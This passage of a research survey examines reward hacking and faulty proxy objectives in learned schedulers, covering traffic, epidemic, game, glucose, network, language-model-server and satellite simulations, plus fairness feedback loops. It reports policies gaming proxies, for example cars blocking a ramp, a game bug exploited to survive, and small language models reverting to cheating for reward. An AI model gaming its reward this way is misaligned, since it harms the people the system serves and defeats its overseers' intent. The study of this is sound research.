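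Even commute time can hide the stopped cars. If the operator averages only completed trips, closing the ramp lowers the mean from 100 seconds to 80. If the operator also counts the stopped cars' waiting time, the mean depends on how long the measurement runs. It is 100 seconds after five minutes, the same as before the closure, and 127 seconds after ten.

### Nine faulty proxies in four simulators

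The merge is one of nine faulty proxies that Pan and colleagues built. They sort the faults into three types. In misweighting, the proxy includes the right goals but gives them the wrong weights. In an ontological fault, it substitutes a different quantity for the intended one, such as velocity for commute time. In a scope fault, it measures the right thing over too small an area. Their example is a city that monitors speeds only on its motorways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

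For each proxy, they trained policies whose parameter counts varied by two to four orders of magnitude. They scored each policy on the proxy reward it was trained to maximise and on the true reward, which they had defined to represent what they wanted.

| Simulator | True objective | Faulty proxy | Fault | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
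| Traffic | Same | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Velocity instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Velocity near the merge only | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID policy | Balance of economic, health and political costs | Too small a penalty for ill health | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID policy | Same | No political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
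| Riverraid (video game) | Points and smooth movement | Too little weight on movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Same | A penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Low expected cost to the patient | Health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Larger policies did worse on the true reward in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, the decline included a phase transition, a sudden change in behaviour once the policy passed a certain size. Larger policies did worse in one of the four misweighting cases and in four of the five cases covering the other two types. That fits the theorem, which is about omitted attributes, but nine cases are too few to establish a pattern.

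The COVID simulator models an epidemic in a population based on Austin, Texas. Each day the policy sees test results and raises, lowers or keeps the current level of restrictions, on a scale of five levels. When the proxy left out political cost, larger policies imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones. This scored well on the proxy because it kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. But it also meant strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection, which Pan and colleagues reason could provoke unrest. The size of the resulting loss depends on the weight chosen for political cost. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, reuse the simulator and list its weights as 10 for infections, 0.1 for the level of restrictions and 10 for the omitted political cost. A reader who thinks political cost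 deserves a tenth of the weight of infections might well prefer the larger policy.

In Riverraid the player flies a plane along a river, shooting enemies for points. Pan and colleagues rewarded policies for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger policies flew better, survived longer and earned more points for passing checkpoints, so here the faulty proxy and the true reward rose together. However, some policies found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which let them survive without shooting anyone.

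In the glucose simulator, a policy gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. Pan and colleagues defined the true objective from the viewpoint of a patient who has to choose the cheapest treatment. Larger policies lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Insulin was priced at about $0.32 per unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, so the extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented.

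### A correlation that holds until a policy optimises it

Mean velocity is a tempting target because on ordinary roads fast traffic and short commutes go together. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a definition of reward hacking on this observation. They begin with a reference policy, such as a model of how people normally drive. A proxy reward $\tilde{R}$ counts as a proxy for the true reward $R$ if the two correlate over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces:

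$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\frac{\tilde{R} - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \tilde{R})}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}} \cdot \frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0$$

Here $J(\pi, R)$ is the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns, with later rewards discounted, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each reward under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$, trained on the proxy, earns less true reward than the reference policy does:

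$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)$$

Under this definition, an objective that was never related to the goal is simply a wrong objective, and a policy that improves on the reference is not hacking, even if it falls short of the best possible result.

The correlation breaks down because it is measured only on what the reference policy does. People rarely stop on a ramp for good, so such situations carry almost no weight in $r$. Liu and colleagues note that where the reference policy never goes, the correlation does not constrain the true reward, which can be arbitrarily bad there. An operator who validates a proxy against last year's logs has the same problem, because the old scheduler is then the reference policy. If that scheduler never cut off a district, the logs contain no example of a cutoff, and a high correlation does not show how the proxy would score one.

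Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies to maximise mean velocity in the same merge simulator and scored them on the true reward, the negative of total commute time. The human-driving model scored −2.28 thousand. Policies that maximised the proxy blocked the ramp and scored a median of −57.38 thousand over five training runs, about 25 times as bad. Policies trained on the true reward scored −0.93 thousand, better than the human model, which suggests that the proxy caused the failure rather than reinforcement learning as such. In the COVID simulator, policies trained on the proxy scored −29.57, against −12.26 for the reference policy. The paper's main proposal is a remedy that keeps the trained policy close to the reference policy.

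Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation between velocity and commute reward in the merge, whereas Pan and colleagues had found a negative one. Both can be right, because Laidlaw and colleagues measured it moment by moment under human-like driving, while Pan and colleagues measured it over runs of policies they had trained themselves. By Pan and colleagues' measure, the merge is a weak test of whether optimising a proxy harder can lower true reward, because the proxy was a poor guide from the start. But the merge was the only environment they checked where the correlation was negative. In the others, true reward fell even though it correlated positively with the proxy, except where the correlation was very high.

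### How much weight the simulations bear

Pan and colleagues built all nine proxies to be faulty, with the true reward at hand, so five cases out of nine is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail. An engineer choosing a metric for a network may choose a worse one, or may notice the problem in the first week and add a term to correct it. The simulated drivers also cannot take another route or complain to the motorway authority.

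Researchers choose which reward to call "true". In the glucose simulator, Pan and colleagues treat health risk as the faulty proxy and cost as the true objective. Laidlaw and colleagues do the reverse and also find reward hacking, with policies trained on cost earning a true reward of −599.0 thousand, against −72.6 thousand for the reference policy. Optimising either quantity alone damages the other, which supports the theorem's basic mechanism. But whether a result counts as misalignment always depends on someone's judgement of what matters.

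Model size is only a rough measure of how hard a policy optimises, because larger networks do not always make more capable policies. Pan and colleagues therefore tried three other measures. Longer training in Riverraid first raised the true reward and then lowered it, even though larger models had done no harm there. In the traffic simulator they let policies of the same size control acceleration more finely, and in the COVID simulator they gave policies more test results. Both changes lowered the true reward, the second only slightly. The proxy reward stayed roughly the same in both, so these policies did not harm the public by raising their proxy scores. They show instead that two policies with the same proxy score can treat people differently. The harm also did not appear in every run, as only 7 of the 23 merge policies that one author could grade clearly were problematic.

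Other teams have since reproduced the basic behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, again report cars blocking the ramp when the target is mean velocity, and strict lockdowns at low infection rates when the proxy omits political cost. Like Laidlaw and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, they use the same simulators as Pan and colleagues. The agreement between these studies makes it unlikely that the result came from a lucky training run or a coding error in the first one. It adds little evidence about real roads, because all four papers share any unrealistic features of the simulator.

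Optimising a proxy harder does not always do more harm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues corrected the faulty proxies using comparisons between pairs of simulated runs, then trained policies on the corrected proxies for longer. With the extra training, true performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and COVID simulators. It eventually fell in the glucose simulator, so the correction there had not removed every flaw.

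Scarcity also matters. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies whether small language models that can earn reward by solving problems or by cheating return to cheating after a phase of honest solving. When the researchers made the problems easier, Phi-4-mini-instruct never went back to cheating, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer of them, still did. Limiting how many correct answers could count at each training step brought the cheating back sooner in both models. Language models solving problems are very different from schedulers, but the finding resembles the effect of spare capacity on user B, in that the harmful strategy loses its advantage when the legitimate one earns enough reward.

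Pan and colleagues also concluded that phase transitions come with little warning, so they proposed a task for detecting the resulting policies. *SimHack* (2026) suggests that this conclusion is less general. Its method learns how reward hacking develops in a set of reference runs, then predicts when it will begin in a new run before training starts. The predictions carried over to runs with other model sizes, learning rates and prompt orderings, although the paper presents the method as a way to compare risks rather than as an exact forecast. The method also needs reference runs, which an operator facing a network's first serious shortage may not have.

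### When badly served users leave the data

In all these simulations, the population stays the same while the policy changes. Real users can give up and leave. If the operator then retrains the system on data from those who remain, the next version will be optimised even less for people like those who left.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this loop for systems such as speech recognisers, which developers usually train to make the average error as small as possible. The expected number of users in group $k$ changes from one round to the next as

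$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\, \nu(\mathcal{R}_k) + b_k$$

where $\mathcal{R}_k$ is the group's average error, $\nu$ is the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the error rises, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. After each round the developer retrains the system on whoever is there.

The loop can start from equality. Suppose one group wants the answer −1, another wants +1, and the system gives everyone the average of what its current users want. A user's error is the squared distance from that answer. With 500 users in each group, the answer is 0 and both groups have an error of 1. If the split becomes 600 to 400 in favour of +1, the answer moves to 0.2, the larger group's error drops to 0.64 and the smaller group's rises to 1.44. If a fraction $e^{-\mathcal{R}}$ of each group stays, where $\mathcal{R}$ is the group's error, the larger group keeps 53% of its users and the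 smaller one 24%. If 316 newcomers then join each group, the number that would have kept both at 500, the larger group's share grows from 60% to 60.6% and the next answer moves further towards +1. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the equal split is unstable in this example, and that the only other steady states are those where the system gives one group exactly what it wants.

Equality breaks down when improving service for one group makes it enough worse for the other, and users leave quickly enough in response. If a single system can serve both groups well without compromise, a chance imbalance does no lasting damage.

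In a simulation with two groups of equal size, one classifier could serve both well, but the best classifier for either group alone was no better than chance for the other. Accuracy was high and similar for both groups at the start. Random fluctuations then left one group slightly smaller, and after 500 rounds almost none of the data came from it.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the idea on people. They trained autocomplete systems on tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English, mixed in five proportions, and asked 1,000 online workers to type sample tweets with them. The workers rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers fed these answers into the equation above. In the simulation, about 70% of the minority users stayed under ordinary training, against 85% under a method designed to protect the worst-served users. Nobody actually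 left a service, because the workers were answering a survey question about tweets assigned to them and the rounds were simulated.

The average can improve while this happens. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that a shrinking minority counts for less and less in overall accuracy. Suppose 90 users get correct results 95% of the time and 10 get them 60% of the time, for an average of 91.5%. If eight of the ten leave and accuracy for the remaining two drops to 40%, the average rises to 93.8% because it no longer includes the eight who left, just as a latency report excludes refused requests.

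A learned scheduler could enter a similar loop. Residents of a badly served district cancel their subscriptions or stop trying at busy hours. The logs then show little demand there, and a policy retrained on them has less data on serving the district. But unlike in speech recognition, users who leave a crowded network free capacity for the rest, including their neighbours, and the model leaves this out. If the shortage ends as a result, a scheduler that maximises throughput has spare airtime for the remaining users who need more of it to move the same amount of data. Which effect is stronger would depend on how quickly users leave, how short capacity is and how often the operator retrains the policy.

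## Laboratory tests of schedulers in data centres, language-model servers and mobile networks

In the traffic and epidemic studies, researchers simulated both the system and the people who depended on it. Other researchers have run schedulers on real servers and radio equipment, with scripted requests or test devices in place of users. Most of these schedulers follow hand-written rules, so the results are better evidence about the effects of objectives than about the effects of machine learning.

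### A search service that runs short queries first

Serving short queries first could favour groups of people who type shorter queries. *Demographic Bias in Data Center Scheduling Systems* (Mahdizadeh Shahri) tested this with men's and women's searches.

The test service searched 4.3 million Wikipedia documents for those containing every word of a query. Several servers each held a share of the documents, and another server sent them the query and combined their answers. Mahdizadeh Shahri added a shortest-job-first scheduler and sent queries that followed published figures on what men and women type into search engines. According to those figures, men usually type shorter queries, which take less time to process. The scheduler did not use the searcher's sex. At every load, the 99th-percentile latency was higher for women's queries:

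| Queries per second | Men's queries (ms) | Women's queries (ms) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.1 |
| 1,500 | 1.46 | 1.59 | 1.1 |
| 2,000 | 3.03 | 3.26 | 1.1 |
| 2,500 | 4.63 | 5.10 | 1.1 |
| 3,000 | 4.71 | 11.72 | 2.5 |
| 3,500 | 6.25 | 47.37 | 7.6 |

Up to 2,500 queries a second, the gap is about 10% or less, which could reflect the extra processing time of longer queries. Above that rate, the gap widens quickly, as theory predicts when short jobs fill most of the server's time. If the operator wanted 99% of queries answered within 10 milliseconds, the service would miss that target for women at 3,000 queries a second but still meet it for men at 3,500.

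No real users took part, and the result depends on the published query lengths, which may not hold for other services. Mahdizadeh Shahri also ran no other scheduler for comparison. Under first-come-first-served, both groups would wait in the same queue, so the priority rule probably explains most of the gap at high load. But it is unclear how much faster the women's queries would have been under that scheduler, or how much slower the men's. Few people would notice a delay of 47 milliseconds, which is far from a denial of service.

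Mahdizadeh Shahri suspects that rural users could lose out in a similar way, because some earlier designs give priority to requests with shorter network delays or from users closer to the server. The experiment did not include location.

A learned scheduler might exploit differences between users that its engineers never considered. Rangarajan, Chen and colleagues suggest patience as an example in *Designing Equitable Data Center Scheduling Systems*. Suppose two requests arrive together and each takes two seconds. One person gives up after three seconds and the other after five. Serving the impatient person first completes both requests, while the reverse order loses one. A scheduler rewarded for completed requests would learn to serve the patient person second. If older people are more patient, they would usually wait longer.

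Rangarajan and colleagues planned to test this in stages. Volunteers would look up information on a small wiki whose pages loaded at secretly varied speeds, then rate their satisfaction. The team would use the ratings to see whether tolerance of delay varies with age or language. They would then train an existing learned scheduler on data reflecting any differences and measure how much its performance improved. The proposal reports no results.

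### Five devices on a 5G network

In the two-user radio example, a scheduler that maximised total throughput never served user B. In *ALLSTaR*, Elkael, Polese and colleagues (2025) ran a rule of this kind, which always favours the device with the best signal, on a private 5G network in their laboratory and compared it with 17 other schedulers. A language model wrote the code for 14 of the 18 from the research papers that proposed them. The other four, including the best-signal rule, were standard designs.

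The network had five devices. Two were in direct view of the antenna, one had a good signal in a neighbouring server room, and two had weak signals because of thick walls. In the first test, the researchers sent each device 24 Mb/s of traffic, or 120 Mb/s in total, slightly more than the 105 to 110 Mb/s the channel could carry with perfect signals. Each scheduler ran ten times, for seven minutes each time. The researchers counted a device as starved if it failed to set up a data session or received nothing for more than 30 seconds.

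The best-signal rule starved at least one device in every run. Elkael and colleagues found this unsurprising, because the two devices behind the walls never had a better signal than the other three. A scheduler that mixed the best-signal rule with proportional fairness starved a device in 70% of runs. Under proportional fairness alone, the two devices behind the walls averaged 13.25 and 14.00 Mb/s, while the others averaged between 15 and 20 Mb/s.

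A second test used bursts of traffic, and the best-signal rule again starved a device every time. This result is harder to explain because total demand averaged only about 40 Mb/s. Each device received 16 Mb/s during bursts, which lasted about half the time. In the two-user example, spare capacity brings B back into service, but here the starved device may have failed to connect in the first place. The researchers' definition of starvation covers both a failure to connect and a long silence.

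One of the other schedulers allows a direct test of how the fairness setting affects devices. It ranks devices by $R^{\beta}/\bar{x}^{\gamma}$, where $R$ is again the rate a device could receive at that moment and $\bar{x}$ is its recent average rate. This gives the same order as the alpha-fair rule $R/\bar{x}^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha = \gamma/\beta$. Elkael and colleagues tried three settings, then multiplied the score by each device's queue length. In the table, the Gini index is 0 when all devices receive the same throughput, and the delays are 95th percentiles from the test with bursts.

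| $\alpha$ | Gini index | Delay (s) | Gini index with queue length | Delay with queue length (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 1.2 | 0.11 | 1.60 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 5.34 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

Lowering alpha made throughput less equal and lengthened the delays, as expected from the formula. Adding queue length to the score removed most of the delay at every setting, because a waiting device builds up a longer queue, which raises its score until the scheduler serves it.

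Schedulers meant to protect weak devices did not always do so. One designed to help users at the edge of a cell gave one of them 11.07 Mb/s, down from 13.25 Mb/s under proportional fairness, while total throughput rose by 18%. Elkael and colleagues suspect a feedback loop. The scheduler identifies edge users by their low recent throughput. When it helps some devices, the recent throughput of the others falls, so even devices with good signals start to qualify for help. They suggest identifying edge users by signal quality instead. In another test, the researchers gave the two weak devices priority and a target delay of 50 milliseconds. With constant traffic, one scheduler starved one of those two devices in every run.

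The team also had a language model assemble schedulers from an operator's written instructions. One instruction was to reserve 80% of the channel for devices with bursts of traffic and provide "some degree of fairness" among the rest. In a test with two such devices and three others, the scheduler easily met the 50-millisecond target for the first two. The other three shared the remaining 20%, and the slowest 5% of their packets took longer than 10.8, 14 and 29 seconds respectively. The operator had deliberately prioritised the devices with bursts of traffic but set no limit on how long the others could wait.

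Learned policies for radio networks can hide a badly served user in their score. Sohaib, Jeong and Jeon (2021), in *Dynamic Multichannel Access via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulate users who each train a policy for sending packets over shared channels. If two users send on the same channel at once, both packets fail. With $N$ channels and $K$ users, where $K$ is at least $N$, each user's target throughput is $N/K$ packets per time slot. The shortfall of user $k$, who is active for $T_k$ slots, is

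$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{T_k}\sum_{t} \max\left(\Gamma_{\text{target},k}(t) - \Gamma_k(t),\ 0\right)$$

where $\Gamma_k(t)$ is the user's recent average throughput and $\Gamma_{\text{target},k}(t)$ the average of the target over the same period. The aim is to minimise the average of $\Delta_k$ over all users, weighted by how long each was active.

Suppose 100 users share ten channels and all are active for the same time, so the target is 0.1. The average shortfall is 0.001 whether every user gets 0.099 or 99 users get 0.1 and one gets nothing. The score is therefore the same for a 1% loss for everyone and a complete loss for one person.

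Sohaib and colleagues report that their method improves both throughput and fairness over earlier learned approaches and over centralised scheduling. Part of the fairness comes from constraining the policy so that no user may send more than $N$ packets in $K$ slots. In the basic model, every packet also takes one slot whoever sends it, so the policy cannot raise throughput by avoiding users whose packets would take longer to send.

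### The same reply in different languages

Language-model servers handle requests of very different lengths. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces a reply one token at a time. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) timed commercial services with replies of 64 to 1,024 tokens. Delay tended to rise with the number of tokens.

The number of tokens depends partly on the language. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary that developers derive mostly from English and other languages common online. It usually keeps a common English word whole but may break an Amharic word into many pieces. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Petrov and colleagues that the same content can take up to about fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another.

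Somide's own figures for GPT-5's tokenizer are lower but still large. Per word, Hausa needs 1.35 times as many tokens as English, Amharic 7.36 times, and Bambara in the N'Ko script 8.92 times. Somide treats these per-word ratios as if they compared texts with the same meaning, and therefore uses them as multipliers for generation time. But languages differ in how many words they need to say the same thing. If an Amharic translation has 20% fewer words than the English original, the ratio for the same content is 5.9, not 7.36.

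*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) avoids this problem by counting all the tokens in matching texts. Marathi needed 5.04 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokenizer and 1.82 times as many with GPT-4o's. For Hindi, the ratio fell from 4.78 to 1.57. Amharic also needs far fewer tokens with Google's Gemma 4, at 2.47 times as many as English according to Somide, but N'Ko needs about nine times as many as English with every tokenizer in that comparison. Much of the disadvantage therefore comes from the choice of vocabulary, which developers can change to reduce it. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) estimates that a larger vocabulary would make an existing model 2.2 to 3.7 times faster per character in Thai, Bengali, Vietnamese and Hindi, but up to about 9% slower in English and computer code.

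A few small tests have timed the difference:

- In *BHARATI* (2026), a tokenizer built for Indian languages cut a 100-word Tamil reply from about 890 tokens to 205. The median response time fell from 12.4 to 2.9 seconds, almost exactly in proportion. The model had only 15 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial one.
- *LoMASA* (2026) tested a sales assistant whose Korean replies took a median of 5.95 seconds to generate, against 4.71 for Chinese ones. The Korean replies had 31% more tokens, but the test included only 5 to 17 replies per language.
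- Dixit and Dixit (2026), in *The Script Tax*, compared two ways of writing the same sentences, without naming the scripts. The one with 3.4 times as many tokens ran 16.5 times slower on two older models that analyse text instead of generating it. The paper attributes this to computing costs that rise roughly with the square of the length, but 3.4 squared is only about 11.6, so something else may have contributed.

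These tests measure how long a model takes to process or generate text, but not how long requests in different languages wait in a shared queue. The token counts and the way some schedulers work suggest that such a queue could add to the disadvantage.

Suppose a server generates 100 tokens a second and handles one request at a time. Nine people want 200-token replies in English, and one wants the same reply in a language that needs seven times as many tokens. Each English reply takes 2 seconds, and the reply in the other language takes 14. If the server handles the ten requests in random order, the long reply waits 9 seconds on average and finishes after 23. If the server handles the shortest first, the long reply always waits 18 seconds and finishes after 32. The tenth person goes last because of their language, although they asked for no more than anyone else.

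### How far short-first scheduling would go

Many servers instead take requests in order of arrival. *A Survey on Efficient Inference for Large Language Models* (2024) lists several widely used serving systems that do this, and *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) still describes it as typical. With this approach, one long reply can hold up many short ones behind it.

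Serving short replies first is harder than running short queries first because the length of a reply is unknown in advance. *Efficient LLM Scheduling by Learning to Rank* (2024) uses a trained model to rank requests by expected reply length. *Ranking Before Serving* (2025) builds a similar predictor into vLLM, a common open-source serving system. The predictor scores every waiting request, and the scheduler sorts them from shortest to longest expected reply and moves the top ones into the next batch. The scheduler's designers still set the rule that short replies go first.

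Predictions may be less reliable in some languages. In *LEAP* (2026), a predictor worked well on several new datasets, but after a larger shift in language it needed updates from completed requests to rank well again. *Equinox* (2025) found that absolute prediction errors grow with the length of the reply. Such errors could move requests in an unfamiliar language forward in the queue if the predictor underestimates the length of the replies, or back if it overestimates it.

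Some of these schedulers include safeguards against starvation, in which long requests are put off indefinitely. *Ranking Before Serving* uses a threshold to prevent this, and *Clairvoyant* (2026) moves a request to the front once it has waited three times as long as short requests wait on average. In the example above, short requests wait 8 seconds on average, so the limit would be 24 seconds. The long reply starts after 18 seconds, so the rule would not help it unless short requests kept arriving and pushed its wait past the limit. During a lasting overload, most requests would probably exceed the limit, and the queue would largely revert to order of arrival.

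*Beyond Prediction* (2026) tested directly for starvation by running a language model on eight graphics processors at about 99% of capacity. Nine out of ten requests had replies of 100 tokens, and the rest had replies of 6,000. No scheduler starved the long requests, not even those that knew every length in advance and served the shortest first. But the paper defines starvation as long requests waiting longer and longer as the test goes on, so a group whose requests always took twice as long as everyone else's would not count as starved. The test also kept demand below capacity, whereas Dong and Ibrahim's result, in which customers with long jobs never get service, requires demand to exceed it.

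### Equal shares and limits on the largest share

Another approach is to divide capacity fairly among clients, the customers or applications that share a server. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024), by Sheng and colleagues, explains why methods from computer networks are hard to apply to language-model servers. A network can estimate the resources a packet needs before sending it, but the length of a reply is unknown until the model finishes. Output tokens also take longer to process than input tokens, and the server's capacity depends on the mix of the two. Sheng and colleagues therefore calculate each client's service from its token counts and schedule requests to share service fairly by that measure.

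This protects a client with a few requests from one that floods the server. But it measures fairness in tokens. If two clients receive the same number of tokens, and one serves people whose language needs five times as many for the same content, those people get a fifth as much text. A scheduler could correct for this by dividing each client's token count by the ratio for its language, but that client would then get more computing time.

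Park and Kim (2026), in *Computable Fairness*, propose a limit on how much any single client may take. They simulate 1,000 tenants, their word for clients, who compete for computing time. Each tenant has a score $z_i$ for its contribution, and the scheduler chooses tenant $i$ with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{\beta z_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta z_j}}$$

When $\beta$ is close to zero, all tenants have about the same chance. As it grows, the top-scoring tenant gets nearly everything. The controller measures the largest share that any tenant has recently received and lowers $\beta$ if that share exceeds a target. It also caps each tenant's probability and gives the excess to the others.

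The simulation included a surge in demand, a period when one tenant's score was artificially high, and a loss of a quarter of the capacity. Averages over ten runs were as follows:

| Policy | Jobs completed per step | Mean latency (steps) | 95th-percentile latency (steps) | Highest share of one tenant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tenants take turns | 3.00 | 229 | 1,250 | 53% |
| Highest score first | 3.23 | 41 | 184 | 47% |
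| Fixed $\beta$ | 3.21 | 80 | 482 | 47% |
| Adjusted $\beta$ and cap | 3.23 | 66 | 383 | 36% |

With the cap, the largest share exceeded its target only 1.3% of the time, compared with 10.9% under the highest-score policy. Throughput was almost the same, but any policy that roughly kept up with demand would have completed a similar number of jobs, because about 3.29 arrived per step under the simulation's settings. The cap's drawback was higher latency, with a mean about 60% above that of the highest-score policy.

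A limit on the largest share does not guarantee any tenant a minimum. Three tenants could each take a third of the capacity, without any of them exceeding 36%, and leave nothing for the other 997. In the simulation, a tenant's score is minus the logarithm of its rank, so at $\beta = 2$ the top tenant is a million times as likely to be chosen as the last one when both have work waiting. Taking turns never skips a tenant with work waiting, yet it produced the highest peak share of all, so peak share is a poor guide to who is left out. Park and Kim acknowledge that it does not capture every aspect of fairness and recommend adding starvation rates and tail latency. They did not compare their controller with proportional or max-min fairness.

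## Models of satellite networks and electricity grids when power is short

The laboratory tests limited airtime and computing time, but none limited electricity. When a satellite or power grid runs short of electricity, its software has to choose which users to cut off. Operators can't cause a shortage on a working system as an experiment, so most of the evidence comes from simulations.

### How a satellite shares a few beams

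A broadband satellite covers far more ground than its beams can serve at once. Engineers divide the ground into cells, and the satellite points each beam at one cell for a few milliseconds before moving it to another, a technique called beam hopping. *Multi-Satellite Beam Hopping and Power Allocation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Fan and colleagues, 2025) simulates five satellites at an altitude of 550 kilometres that together cover 161 cells. Each satellite has eight beams, so at most 40 cells have a beam at any moment. Every 2 milliseconds, a scheduler chooses which cells to serve. If it served them in turn, each cell would get a beam about every 8 milliseconds, and users would hardly notice the gaps.

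The beams also share the satellite's transmitting power, which in this simulation is 39 dBW, or about 7.9 kilowatts. More power lets a beam deliver more data, but with diminishing returns. Xie and colleagues use the standard formula for the data rate $R$ of a beam with bandwidth $B$:

$$R = B \log_2(1 + \text{SINR})$$

SINR is the strength of the signal relative to noise and interference.

Under this formula, a scheduler that maximises throughput can serve both users if it has enough power, whereas in the two-user radio example it never served user B. Suppose two beams each serve one cell with 100 megahertz and do not interfere with each other. With one unit of power, the signal in the first cell is 15 times as strong as the noise, while in the second it is only as strong as the noise. If the satellite has two units to share, it maximises the total by giving the first cell about 1.47 units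 and the second 0.53, which yields 452 and 62 Mb/s. If it has only 0.9 units, it maximises the total, at 386 Mb/s, by giving them all to the first cell and cutting off the second. Splitting the 0.9 units equally would yield 295 and 54 Mb/s, or 349 in total.

The power available depends on sunlight. A satellite at 550 kilometres circles the Earth in about 96 minutes and can spend up to 36 of them in the Earth's shadow, where it runs on its battery. Transmitting at 7.9 kilowatts for those 36 minutes would use about 4.7 kilowatt-hours, even with no losses in the transmitter. Near the equator, satellites overhead enter the shadow about an hour and a half after sunset on the ground. The shortage therefore moves around the world each day and returns to each place at the same hours, including part of the evening.

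Xie and colleagues leave the battery and the eclipse out of their model. Their satellites have the same power limit in every time slot.

### A learned scheduler, step by step

At each step, the policy that Xie and colleagues train observes a state with two parts. The first is the amount of data waiting for each cell. The second is the quality of the radio path from each satellite to each cell. The policy then takes an action, which consists of choosing cells for each satellite's beams and setting the power of each beam. The simulator delivers the data, adds newly arrived data to the queues, discards any that has waited too long, and returns a reward:

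$$r = w\,\frac{\Upsilon}{\Upsilon_{\text{norm}}} - (1-w)\,\frac{\Gamma}{\Gamma_{\text{norm}}} - \text{penalties}$$

Here $\Upsilon$ is the amount of data delivered to all cells in that slot. $\Gamma$ measures delay as the average time data has been waiting in each cell's queue, averaged over the cells. $w$ sets the balance between the two, and the constants marked "norm" put them on a common scale. The penalties apply when several beams cover the same cell or when a satellite exceeds its power limit. Training runs for 10,000 rounds of 200 slots each, though the reward stops rising after about 2,500.

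The delay term gives neglected cells only limited protection, because old data disappears from the queue. If data expires after 100 slots, or 0.2 seconds, a cell that never gets a beam holds data of every age up to 0.2 seconds, averaging about 0.1 seconds. Averaged over 161 cells, this adds about 0.6 milliseconds to $\Gamma$, whether the cell has had no service for a minute or a month. The delay term improves if neglecting the cell shortens the delay in each of the other cells by more than about 0.6 milliseconds.

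In a test with demand of 100 to 300 Mb/s per cell, the average delay was about 4.6 milliseconds, and most cells stayed below 6 milliseconds. Xie and colleagues plot the results for every cell and acknowledge that some had longer delays, but they give no figure for the worst-served cell.

They also tested a heavier load, 50 to 500 Mb/s per cell, at which the beams could no longer meet all the demand. The learned scheduler delivered 4.6% more data than a simple rule that always serves the cells with the longest delays, and its average delay was 64% lower. The study gives results for individual cells only at the lighter load, where the scheduler met most cells' demand. The lower average delay at the heavier load could therefore mean that nearly every cell got faster service, or that most did while a few got very little.

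The simulation also assumes clear skies and gives every cell the same receiving antenna, so the power needed to serve a cell varies only with its position and the interference it receives. On a real network, rain and old equipment would widen these differences and increase the incentive to neglect some cells.

*Demand-Aware Beam Hopping and Power Allocation for Load Balancing* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) includes fairness in the objective. Its learned schedulers are optimised for both high throughput and similar delays across cells. The paper reports an average delay of 12 milliseconds, a reduction of about 72.5% in the load difference between satellites, and better fairness between cells than the methods it was compared with. The load figure does not measure service on the ground, because two satellites can carry equal loads while each provides too little capacity to one of its cells.

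### Routing and batteries in the ConstellAI project

*On the Role of AI in Managing Satellite Constellations* (Stock, Fraire and colleagues, 2025) describes ConstellAI, a project funded by the European Space Agency that tested reinforcement learning on two tasks.

The first was to route data between satellites with as little delay as possible, much like the routing software in the Space Review scenario. The state is the satellite holding a data packet, and the action is to send the packet to a neighbouring satellite. The reward is the negative of the travel and queueing time for that step, plus 100 when the packet arrives. The policy keeps a table of how well each choice has worked and updates it after every step.

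Stock and colleagues plot ten pairs of satellites for which the learned router was 0.4 to 4.2 milliseconds faster than a standard shortest-path method that ignored queues. On other routes, it was sometimes much slower. The learned router did better when satellites failed. When up to ten satellites on the planned route were unresponsive, the shortest-path method had no other route prepared, but the learned table still contained a slower one. Stock and colleagues note that operators can also prepare several routes in advance without machine learning.

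In this test, a policy optimised for latency kept data flowing where a fixed method failed. But the simulation draws queueing times at random, so sending a packet along one route does not delay other packets. The test therefore could not reproduce the scenario, in which one region's traffic crowds out another's.

The second task does include batteries and eclipses, but for satellites that photograph the Earth. The state lists each satellite's battery charge and memory use, whether it is in sunlight, and whether it can reach a target or a ground station. Over a time slot of length $\tau$, the battery charge $b$ changes as follows:

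$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \tau\,(\text{solar charging} - \text{background use} - \text{transmission})$$

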